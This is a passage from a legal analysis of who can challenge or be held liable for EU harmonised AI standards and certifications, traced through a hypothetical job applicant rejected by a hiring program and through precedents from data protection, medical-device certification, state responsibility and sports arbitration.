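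When a national court refers a question about a standard's validity, the Court of Justice has to decide whether it may judge the standard itself. The treaty lets it rule on the validity of acts of EU institutions and bodies, and CEN is neither. In James Elliott, the Court extended its power of interpretation to a privately written standard. One could argue that it must also be able to review such a standard's validity, since otherwise part of EU law would escape the Charter. A 2021 case brought by the French banking federation gives this argument some support. The Court held that guidelines from the European Banking Authority were not binding, so nobody could seek their annulment, but that it could still examine their validity when a national court asked. The Authority is an EU agency, though, and extending that ruling to a private association would be a considerable step.

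The Court could review a standard's content without taking that step, but only by asking whether the Commission should have accepted the standard. The Charter binds the Commission, and the EU's standardisation law requires the Commission to check that a standard "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover" before citing it. The AI Act, for example, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If a standard allowed providers to ignore such a bias, it would not satisfy that requirement, and the Commission would have acted unlawfully in citing it. The judges would have to read the standard to decide this.

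The most useful precedent comes from data protection. In 2000 the Commission decided that American companies adequately protected Europeans' personal data if they certified that they followed a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbour. Thousands of companies used this self-certification system. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection regulator, which declined to investigate. An Irish court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which struck down the Commission's decision in 2015. The Court said that because privacy was at stake, the Commission had little discretion and the Court's review should be strict.

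The Court struck down the Commission's Safe Harbour decision without examining the content of the Safe Harbour principles, because the Commission had failed to establish that American law protected the data. Similarly, the Court could rule that the Commission never properly checked an AI standard against the Charter, and give no guidance on what the standard should have required.

How closely the judges would review a standard depends on its subject. EU courts usually accept complex technical assessments unless they find an obvious error, and they would probably do the same with EN 18286, which covers a company's internal procedures. A standard that set an acceptable gap in error rates between ethnic groups would invite a stricter review, like the one in Schrems. If the Court then declared the citation invalid, every provider that relied on it would lose the presumption of conformity. CEN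 and CENELEC could keep selling the text, and the woman's case would return to the national court, where the regulator would have to assess the hiring program without the presumption.

### Whether a standard can certify respect for rights

Gornet and Maxwell raise a problem beyond who may sue. They argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether someone's rights have been violated depends too much on context and is for a judge to determine. A laboratory can measure how much nickel a watch strap releases, and the answer is the same for everyone who wears it, but whether a hiring program discriminates unlawfully depends on the job, the applicants, the employer's reasons and the alternatives. They still think standards can be useful for encouraging good practice.

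A standard that sets a figure for bias has to choose between measures of fairness, and statistics cannot settle which choice is fair. Suppose a program screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second are qualified. The program accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are identical. In the first group it accepts 400 qualified and 50 unqualified people, so 89% of those accepted are qualified. In the second it accepts 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people, so 67% are qualified. An employer who notices this may start to distrust successful candidates from the second group. When the groups differ like this, a program can equalise either the error rates or the reliability of its acceptances, but not both unless its predictions are perfect.

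Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, found that the two documents on data and bias that the committee had approved by then, neither a full standard, did not address this question directly. They warn that a standard may turn out too vague to guide anyone or too rigid to suit the variety of AI systems and social values. In its 2025 draft of the amended request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights. That expertise may improve the drafts, but the committee would still choose between two kinds of fairness. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), would bar standards from defining fundamental rights at all.

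Gornet and Maxwell's argument is strongest against standards that claim to settle whether a system is fair. It is weaker against standards that tell a provider to test for bias, record the results and explain its decisions, because a judge can still decide whether the system is fair. The presumption of conformity also covers only the AI Act's requirements, so an employer who breaks equality law by relying on a biased program cannot defend itself by showing that the provider followed a standard. The practical danger is that regulators who are short of time may treat a certified procedure as proof of a fair result. Vague standards, which Gornet fears for other reasons, would leave judges more room to decide, but they would also be harder to challenge because a standard with few specific rules rarely permits anything unlawful.

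### Optional, rebuttable and open to refusal

Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, as the Commission and other defenders of the system say, and the Court relied on a similar point when it limited the effect of the standard in James Elliott. But Gornet and Maxwell and the European Ombudsman point out that providers may have no other workable option in practice. This legal freedom also does little to help a rejected applicant, because the provider decides whether to follow the standard.

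The presumption of conformity can also be rebutted, although the European Commission says it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A well-staffed regulator with access to the provider's files could meet that burden. If a national authority acts against a system that follows a standard, and the Commission agrees that the standard is at fault, the AI Act requires the Commission to open the formal objection procedure. This is the most direct way for one person's case to change a standard, but the authority decides whether to act, and the person affected seldom has the evidence to persuade it.

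The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard is a more serious safeguard, and there is evidence that the Commission is willing to use it. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, because ISO and the EU legislature understood "risk" differently. JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 instead. But refusal has become harder. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules, partly because standards were late, and in February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write its own specifications. If a weak standard on bias arrives in the autumn of 2027, the Commission will have to either cite it or leave thousands of providers without a standard weeks before the rules take effect.

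## Whom can a person sue when a certified AI system causes harm?

A person harmed by an AI system usually has a better claim against the company that used it than against anyone who approved it. Suppose that in 2028 a woman in Germany comes back from maternity leave and applies for a job with a chain of shops. The chain ranks applicants with a newly launched program that marks them down for recent gaps in employment, and rejects her without an interview. The developer followed a harmonised standard, did its own assessment and declared that the program met the AI Act's requirements. The Act requires no outside assessment of hiring systems, so nobody else has examined the program.

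### The employer

EU equality law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment. A program that marks down applicants for employment gaps will hurt more women than men, so the employer would have to show that the practice is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The developer's careful assessment would not be a defence, because a rejected applicant does not have to prove that the employer was at fault. The Court of Justice held this in Draehmpaehl v Urania (1997), where a German company had advertised for a female assistant and ignored a man's application.

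The applicant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and an outsider will struggle to find such facts. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had rejected twice for the same job, asked whether it had hired someone else and why. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the company did not have to tell her, but that a judge could hold a complete refusal to give information against it.

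Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a more definite right. The chain must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July amendments. Only a person who was subject to the decision can use this right, which excludes competitors. The Act's preamble describes decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* shows, so the chain may argue that a manager made the decision. The explanation also comes from the employer, which may know little about how the program weighs employment gaps.

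Data-protection law may entitle a person to a fuller explanation if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. If the company claimed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court had to weigh those secrets against her interests.

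Even a strong case may bring little compensation. German law caps it at three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, a limit the Court accepted in Draehmpaehl. The law also normally gives applicants only two months from the rejection to make a claim.

### The developer

The AI Act creates no right to damages, so the applicant would have to sue the developer under national law. In Germany, a person can claim damages for breach of a statute meant to protect people like them. Because the Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights, a German court might accept that its rules on biased data protect job applicants. She would then have to overcome the presumption of conformity that comes with the harmonised standard, and show that the program's ranking was the reason she did not get the job.

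The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim without proving fault. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. Manufacturers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online platforms can be liable under the directive, but certifiers cannot. A patient injured by a defective AI medical device could therefore sue its maker under the directive, but would have to rely on national fault rules to sue the notified body that approved it.

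The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have suited the applicant better. It was not limited to physical harm, and it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

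### Complaining to a regulator

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants do not seem to need to have been harmed or to have a legal interest of their own, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* suggests that companies could use the procedure against competitors. The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right to a decision.

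The applicant's position is weaker if the developer built the program on its own general-purpose model, because the AI Office would then be in charge of oversight. If a national authority sends the Office a reasoned request, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Office can also investigate after an individual complains, but the Act does not require it to reply to the individual. If it opened a case and closed it without finding a breach, the applicant could challenge that decision only in the EU courts, where she would probably lack standing.

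An authority that takes up the complaint must evaluate the system if it has sufficient reason to believe that the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If it finds a breach, it can order the developer to correct the system or withdraw it from the market within at most 15 working days.

Article 82 allows the authority to act even against a system that complies with the Act. If the program presents a risk to fundamental rights, the authority must require the developer to remove that risk, after consulting the national body that protects those rights. Article 82 fits the applicant's case best, because the standard may have allowed the program to mark down applicants for employment gaps. The European Commission then consults the governments and companies concerned and decides whether the national measure was justified. Only the authority can start this procedure, and the person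 who complained has no part in it.

Under Article 77, the market surveillance authority must help equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights get a developer's documents. If the documents do not establish whether there was discrimination, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. A test could run the same application through the program with and without a year's gap, which would give the applicant the evidence she lacks.

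Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC), in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, called for revisions to help equality bodies obtain, understand and use the documentation promptly. An equality body's enforcement powers must come from national law, as Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, so what it can do with the results depends largely on that law. Some equality bodies can support a claimant in court, but the Act's confidentiality rules limit what they can share with the claimant.

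### Certifiers and the breast-implant cases

Article 44 of the AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". A developer can clearly appeal when a notified body refuses or withdraws its certificate. The reference to issued certificates might also allow a competitor or an affected person to appeal, since a developer rarely objects to receiving a certificate. But the legislators did not specify who may appeal or who hears the case, so a notified body could try to limit the procedure to its own clients.

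None of this helps the applicant while developers assess their own hiring systems. The European Commission can require outside assessment of these systems without new legislation, which would give her a certifier to sue. The best guide to her chances is the litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

PIP saved money by filling many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. A court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* reported that PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants and that more than 18,000 French women had had theirs removed. TÜV Rheinland, the German certification company that acted as the notified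 body, had carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach. Because PIP was bankrupt, women sued its insurer, their surgeons, clinics, a public health agency and TÜV.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in a German clinic in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it had announced its visits in advance and had never physically examined an implant. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read a manufacturer's business records. But it must work with due diligence, and it must take all necessary steps if there is evidence that a product may not comply.

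The Court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but that the EU directive gave patients no right to damages if a notified body did the work badly, leaving that question to national law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call this distinction somewhat artificial, since notified bodies have a duty to protect patients but patients cannot sue under EU law for its breach. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because her evidence did not show that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud.

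French courts took longer and disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the Aix decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court. That court found TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP le certificateur TÜV à nouveau condamné*.

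More than 20,000 other women had also won in Toulon in 2017. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the Aix court, which had cleared TÜV six years earlier, upheld their victory. It confirmed an interim payment of €3,000 for anxiety to each of 13,456 women but rejected the claims of 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model.

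The decisive evidence was PIP's own purchasing records, examined in a criminal investigation. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel but left its purchases of approved gel unaltered, so the records showed that it bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) agreed that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

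The judges left the finding of fault in place but sent most of the rest of the case to the appeal court in Lyon, because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a companion ruling the same day, the Cour de cassation found the Paris court's starting date of September 2006 too late. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported, almost thirteen years after the fraud came to light, that thirteen women had won larger sums, averaging €16,555 each.

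The German and French courts both applied the Court of Justice's test, so the different results seem to come mostly from the evidence. The French judges could use the findings of a criminal investigation, whereas the German judges had to rely on what Schmitt could present. A rejected job applicant would be closer to Schmitt's position. The equivalent of PIP's purchasing records would be the developer's test results, such as a log showing that almost nobody with a recent year of leave reached the shortlist. If the certifier had seen that log and done nothing, she could argue that it had ignored a warning sign.

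But PIP sold a different product from the one TÜV had approved, whereas the hiring program would be working exactly as its certifier had approved it. The applicant would therefore have to show that the approval itself was careless. She would also be claiming for a lost job, while the women claimed for physical and psychological harm, which courts compensate more readily.

A certifier hired for a government scheme may also claim the government's immunity from suit. In 2006 the ferry Al Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea, killing about a thousand people. The Italian company Rina had inspected and certified the ferry on behalf of Panama, where it was registered. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Rina in Genoa, and Rina pleaded state immunity. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020), a press summary, Rina could claim immunity only if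 it had been exercising Panama's public powers. The Court left that question to the Italian judges but pointed out that Rina had only checked the ship against requirements that Panama had set. IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020), a commentary by shipping lawyers, notes that the ferry's owners had chosen and paid Rina.

The Rina ruling could matter when a notified body assesses an AI system "on behalf of the Commission", as the July amendments provide. The notified body might argue that anyone harmed by its work should sue the EU instead. Rina is good authority against that argument, since the developer pays the notified body and the notified body applies rules that others have written. But a claimant who wins on this ground has helped show that certification is ordinary business, which makes it harder to argue later that the certifier was exercising public power and owed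 human-rights duties.

### The standards body and the state

The applicant would have a weaker claim against CEN or CENELEC than against a certifier. These bodies never examined the program, and the Act gives standards writers very general duties, such as seeking "to promote investment and innovation" and taking account of fundamental rights. A court is unlikely to read a duty to individual job applicants into that wording.

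American law has gone further, at least when someone suffers physical injury. In Meneely v. S.R. Smith (2000), a teenager was paralysed after diving into a pool from a board that met a trade association's standard. An appeals court in Washington state upheld a verdict against the association because it knew of the danger and left its standard unchanged. That ruling is much less applicable to a hiring standard that causes only financial loss.

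If the applicant sued Germany because its regulator had ignored her complaint, she would have to show that Germany had seriously breached an EU rule meant to give her rights. In Paul (2004), customers of a failed German bank blamed the banking supervisor for their losses. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave them no right to compensation for poor supervision, even though that law aimed partly to protect depositors. The Court relied on Paul in Schmitt and could easily apply it to the AI Act, under which the regulator must evaluate a system only if it sees sufficient reason to do so. In the United States, the applicant would face sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can be sued only if it consents.

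### The same applicant in Illinois and Connecticut

In Chicago, the applicant would again start with the employer. Since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has expressly barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment. She would have two years to file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and could later go to court. In Connecticut she would have 300 days to complain to the state's human rights commission. Federal law also forbids hiring practices that hurt women disproportionately without a business reason. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to enforce that rule as little as possible, but individuals can still sue.

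A person harmed by an AI system may also have a claim against its developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has a disability, said that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his discrimination case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over forty to join the age-discrimination claims. The agency theory fits software that rejects or ranks people, but it would not cover an auditor that only reported on the software.

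Suing the auditor would be harder. An Illinois auditor might have examined a general-purpose model that the hiring program runs on, but only for catastrophic risks, and only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois Act. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act also prohibits Illinois cities from regulating AI. If courts read that ban broadly, Chicago could not pass a hiring-audit law like New York City's.

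Ordinary negligence law protects auditors too. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), an accounting firm certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show others. A lender relied on the balance sheet and lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court still let the lender sue for fraud, which could include certifying figures without genuinely believing them.

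Other states have since relaxed the rule. Many let people sue if the auditor knew its client meant to influence them with the report, and an Illinois statute gives accountants similar protection. A rejected applicant would fail even this easier test, because she never saw the audit and did not rely on it. Cardozo's concern is serious for AI, since a hiring program may rank millions of people and few audit firms could insure against all their claims. But the lender in Ultramares could have refused the loan or asked for more evidence, a choice that people ranked by an employer's audited program do not have.

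American courts are more willing to make organizations that approve products pay for physical injuries. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that had a magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher because it had encouraged shoppers to trust the seal. A patient who chose an AI medical device for its safety certificate might make a similar claim.

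Connecticut's 2026 Act also relies heavily on the state's Attorney General. It treats breaches of several of its parts, including the rules for AI companions, as unfair trade practices. Consumers can normally sue over such practices, but for these breaches only the Attorney General can. The Attorney General can win a remedy for thousands of people at once but does not have to bring a case.

Under the state's pilot of independent verification organizations, a verification can serve as evidence in certain private lawsuits. This protects the developer much less than immunity would, because a judge or jury can still decide that the developer was careless. The evidence would help the developer most in a negligence case, such as one over leaked medical records, where the question is whether the developer took reasonable care. It would help less against the applicant's discrimination claim, which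 can succeed even if everyone involved was careful.

If a developer uses its verification as evidence, an injured person can question it in court. The developer would want the jury to treat the level of risk the verifying organization set as acceptable as the level a careful company would accept. The injured person could call experts who think that level was too high or the tests too weak. The court would then examine the organization's judgment, but only to decide whether the developer should pay. The verification would stay in force whatever the jury thought of it.

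### Can damages or a complaint replace review?

Damages work best as a substitute for review when someone has done a job badly. The French courts examined TÜV's audits in detail, and the prospect of thousands of claims probably makes other notified bodies more careful. The rejected applicant's case is different because the developer and any certifier may have followed the standard carefully. A negligence claim against them would then fail, even if the standard allowed discrimination. A successful claim against the employer would not change the program.

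Collective claims could make up for the small size of individual awards. The EU lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act. This might be the most effective way to bring such a breach before a court, but courts may decide that job seekers are not consumers, because the rules define consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession.

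A complaint to a regulator can lead to an order under Article 82, which would change the program for everyone, as damages cannot. Whether a complaint can substitute for review depends on what happens when the regulator refuses to act. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that national courts must fully review a data-protection authority's decision on an individual's complaint, not merely check whether the authority handled it properly. Data-protection law expressly lets people sue the authority over such decisions. The AI Act has no such provision, so the applicant would have to rely on national law and the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If a court agreed to hear her case but left the regulator wide discretion, it might rule only on whether the regulator had followed its procedures.

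## When does international law treat a private body's act as the state's?

If the rejected applicant in Germany lost in the national courts, she could complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether any of the 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights has violated someone's rights. The court hears complaints only against states, so she could not bring a case there against CEN, a notified body or the developer. She would have to show either that international law treats the private body's act as Germany's own, or that Germany failed in its own duty to protect her.

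Rules of attribution determine whether an act counts as the state's. The International Law Commission (ILC), a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, wrote the standard version in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply most of their rules on attribution as customary law. Once an act is attributed to the state, a claimant must still show that it broke one of the state's obligations.

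### Ministries, delegates and hired hands

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and police forces. It includes regional and local governments, so the United States is internationally responsible for what Illinois does. A state cannot avoid responsibility by denying in its own law that a body is one of its organs. Some countries' standards institutes are public bodies, and their votes on a European AI standard could be acts of the state. CEN, commercial notified bodies and auditors hired by developers are not state organs, but Article 4 does cover government decisions about them. If Germany designates a careless certifier, or a German regulator drops a complaint because the product has a certificate, that decision is an act of the German state.

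Article 5 matters more for private overseers. It covers bodies outside the state that national law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", but only when they are using that authority. *State responsibility* (2001), the ILC's commentary on the Articles, gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets.

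Article 5 also covers bodies with independent discretion, so an act can be the state's even if the state did not control the decision. In American law, by contrast, the Supreme Court found no state action in the nursing-home case Blum v. Yaretsky because the doctors had used independent judgment. Under Article 5, that independence would not matter if the law had given the doctors governmental authority.

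Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when such a body exceeds its powers or ignores its instructions. A government whose certifier fell within Article 5 therefore could not defend itself by showing that the certifier had broken the rules.

Under Article 8, a private person's conduct is the state's if the person was acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States armed and paid to fight Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control",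 for organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007.

A government could therefore design an audit scheme, pay for it and choose the auditors without becoming responsible for a particular finding. It would be responsible if an official told the auditor to pass a model or copy a certain file, even if the task was not governmental. Governments are also protected from claims about standards, because asking a committee for a standard on bias, for example, falls well short of controlling what it writes.

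Article 11 applies when a state "acknowledges and adopts" private conduct as its own, which requires more than approval. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the International Court held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. An agency that formally adopted an auditor's report might meet the test, as might a legislature that copied a particular edition of a standard into a statute. But the agency's or legislature's own decision already falls under Article 4, so a claimant would seldom need Article 11. Article 11 might help if the complaint is about how the auditor gathered its evidence and the agency knowingly approved those methods.

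### What counts as governmental authority?

The ILC chose not to define "governmental authority". It wrote that, beyond a certain point, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It suggested looking at the content of the body's powers, how the law confers them, their purpose and how far the body answers to government. It also called Article 5 a "narrow category". The law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and permitting an activity as part of general regulation is not enough.

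A notified body is the strongest candidate for Article 5. Its refusal can keep a product off the market, the state monitors it and can withdraw its designation, and its work is meant to protect the public. The AI Act also gives the same assessment to a public authority when police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, so it is difficult to argue that the work is purely commercial when a company does it.

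A government could counter that a notified body only measures products against rules that others have written. It could cite the Rina ferry case, in which the Court of Justice doubted that certifying a ship involved public powers, although that case concerned immunity from suit and the European Court of Human Rights would not have to follow it. The argument is least convincing where the rules are vague and the certifier must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. No leading international judgment settles whether a notified body's acts count as the state's.

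Standards bodies' acts are less likely to be attributed to a state. Their texts have no legal force until the European Commission cites them, and their role comes from EU legislation rather than the law of one state. The Pennsylvania law in Protz is a harder case, because a private association could change injured workers' entitlements just by publishing a new edition of its guide, and a court might well regard that as legislating.

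An Illinois auditor is probably outside Article 5 because it has no power to decide anything. Its access to the developer's files comes closest to a public power. If a court treated that access as a public power, the auditor would resemble the railway company. The state would be responsible for an abusive demand for documents but not for a lenient report, which would help only the developer.

Even when a private body's act is clearly attributable to the state, the person harmed needs somewhere to bring a claim, and a rejected applicant in Chicago has almost nowhere. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights or accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN about breaches of the main treaty on civil and political rights. She could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but the US government regards its recommendations as non-binding.

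### The state's own failure to protect

Claimants can avoid most of these difficulties by complaining about what the state itself failed to do. Human-rights treaties impose positive obligations, which require states to protect people against harm by others, including private bodies.

Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom (1993) concerned a seven-year-old boy whose headmaster at a private boarding school hit him three times on the bottom with a gym shoe for minor breaches of discipline. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the British government's argument that it was not responsible for what happened in a private school. The court reasoned that the state had to secure children's right to education, that private schools were part of how it did so, and that the state could not "absolve itself from responsibility" by delegating its obligations to private bodies. The boy still lost, by five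 votes to four, because the majority thought the punishment too mild to be degrading.

Storck v Germany (2005) matters more for AI oversight because it concerned supervision. In 1977 Waltraud Storck's father had her put in a locked ward of a private psychiatric clinic in Bremen. She was 18, and no court had authorised her detention, which lasted about twenty months. When she escaped, the police brought her back. The European Court of Human Rights held Germany responsible on three separate grounds: the police had returned her, the German courts had interpreted the law on compensation too narrowly, and the state had not supervised the clinic. It held that when a private institution detains people without a court order, the state must not only license it but also check regularly and competently whether their confinement is justified.

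In Ximenes-Lopes v Brazil (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Brazil responsible by both routes. Damião Ximenes Lopes, who had a mental illness, died in 1999, three days after entering a private psychiatric clinic that treated patients for Brazil's public health system. Staff had tied him up and beaten him. Brazil accepted part of the blame. Drawing on the ILC's Articles, the Court attributed the clinic's conduct to Brazil because the clinic was providing care on the state's behalf. It also held that Brazil had failed in its duty to regulate and supervise health care, whether public or private.

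The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, extend the idea to outsourcing in general. Under Principle 5, states should exercise "adequate oversight" when they contract with businesses, or legislate for them, to provide services that may affect human rights. Connecticut's pilot is such a scheme, so under Principle 5 the state should make clear in its memorandum with each verification organization that it expects respect for human rights. The Guiding Principles are not binding, and no court enforces them.

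These cases could help someone the police detained because a certified camera system matched their face to a wanted person's. As in Storck, liberty would be at stake, and a state that had designated a certifier and never checked its work afterwards would have a weak defence. The rejected job applicant has a harder case, because the European Convention contains no right to a job and Germany has not ratified the protocol that contains a general ban on discrimination. She would first have to show that the rejection seriously affected her private life.

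Germany would also have a good answer on the merits. The European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether the legal system as a whole protected the person. In 2017 it found against Romania because the Romanian courts had not properly weighed an employee's privacy when they upheld his dismissal over messages that his employer had monitored. Germany could point to its equality law and its labour courts, where the applicant could sue the chain of shops. If that protection was adequate, the Court would have no reason to object to the lack of any way to challenge the standard or a certificate. A state can therefore meet its positive obligations and still leave an accountability gap.

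### What sport shows

Sports federations are private associations that write worldwide rules, punish people who break them and send appeals to private arbitrators, so disputes about them show how closely courts will examine a private system of rules. Most appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court can set aside CAS decisions, known as awards, only on narrow grounds, such as incompatibility with public policy.

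In Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland could be responsible for the conduct of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which is not a Swiss state court, because the Swiss Supreme Court had upheld the CAS award and so given it legal force. CAS had refused the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein a public hearing and upheld her two-year ban for suspicious blood values. She could not have competed without accepting arbitration, so she had not freely given up her right to a fair trial. The European Court found that the lack of a public hearing violated that right, but it rejected, by five votes to two, her complaint that CAS was not independent. The footballer Adrian Mutu, whom CAS had ordered to pay Chelsea about €17 million, lost his complaint that two of the arbitrators were biased.

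Caster Semenya, a South African runner and Olympic champion, wanted the judges to go further and review the rules themselves. World Athletics' 2018 regulations required her to lower her natural testosterone level to run in certain women's events. CAS rejected her challenge, and the Swiss court dismissed her appeal in 2020. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Article 6 in International Sports Arbitration* (2025) explains that she could not bring a case against World Athletics in Strasbourg because the Convention does not bind it directly. She complained about Switzerland instead. A chamber of seven judges found in 2023 that she had suffered discrimination without adequate safeguards, and the Swiss government asked the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber to reconsider.

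According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025), the Grand Chamber held on 10 July 2025, by 13 votes to 4, that her complaints about private life, discrimination and the lack of an effective remedy fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction. She lived in South Africa, World Athletics was based in Monaco, and Switzerland's only connection with the regulations or their effect on her was the legal proceedings in Lausanne. The Court therefore did not decide whether the regulations violated her rights.

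Her appeal to the Swiss court did create a link with Switzerland, but only for the right to a fair hearing. The Court found, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had violated that right. A private federation had imposed arbitration on her, and the dispute concerned rights that Swiss law treats as fundamental, so the Swiss court had to examine her case with particular rigour. CAS had expressed serious concern about whether athletes could in practice keep their testosterone below the limit, and about the decision to include the 1,500 metres and the mile. The Swiss judges interpreted "public policy" very narrowly and did not follow up those concerns.

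Hinz (2025) criticises the Court for separating, arguably for the first time, procedural from substantive rights when deciding whether a state has jurisdiction. The effect is odd because Swiss judges must now look closely at whether an award respects an athlete's fundamental rights, but if they do so and still get the answer wrong, an athlete living abroad may be unable to have Strasbourg correct it. Still, the judgment makes it harder for the Swiss court to dispose of such cases quickly.

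Where the rule-maker is based also matters. Sportlegis (2025), a sports-law website, contrasts Semenya's case with that of Michel Platini, a former footballer and official banned from the game by FIFA, world football's governing body. FIFA is based in Zurich, and in 2020 the Strasbourg court considered Platini's complaint about his private life, though it rejected it. ISO is based in Geneva, so someone harmed by an ISO standard on AI might establish a link with Switzerland more easily than Semenya did, but would first need a dispute that a Swiss court could hear.

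Three weeks after Semenya, the Court of Justice reviewed the same private system on a different legal basis. RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club, had sold an investment company in Malta 30% of the "economic rights" in three players for €300,000, and 25% in a fourth for €50,000. FIFA, which had banned such deals, fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four registration periods. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the outcome, and when the club sued in Belgium, the CAS award was final under Belgian law.

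In *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that, because FIFA imposes arbitration on clubs and players, a court in an EU state must be able to check whether an award complies with EU public policy, which includes the rules on competition and free movement. That court must examine how the arbitrators interpreted those rules and applied them to the facts, although it may accept their findings of fact. It must also be able to award damages, order the unlawful conduct to stop and grant temporary protection while the case continues. A Swiss court cannot fill this role because Switzerland is outside the EU and its judges cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice.

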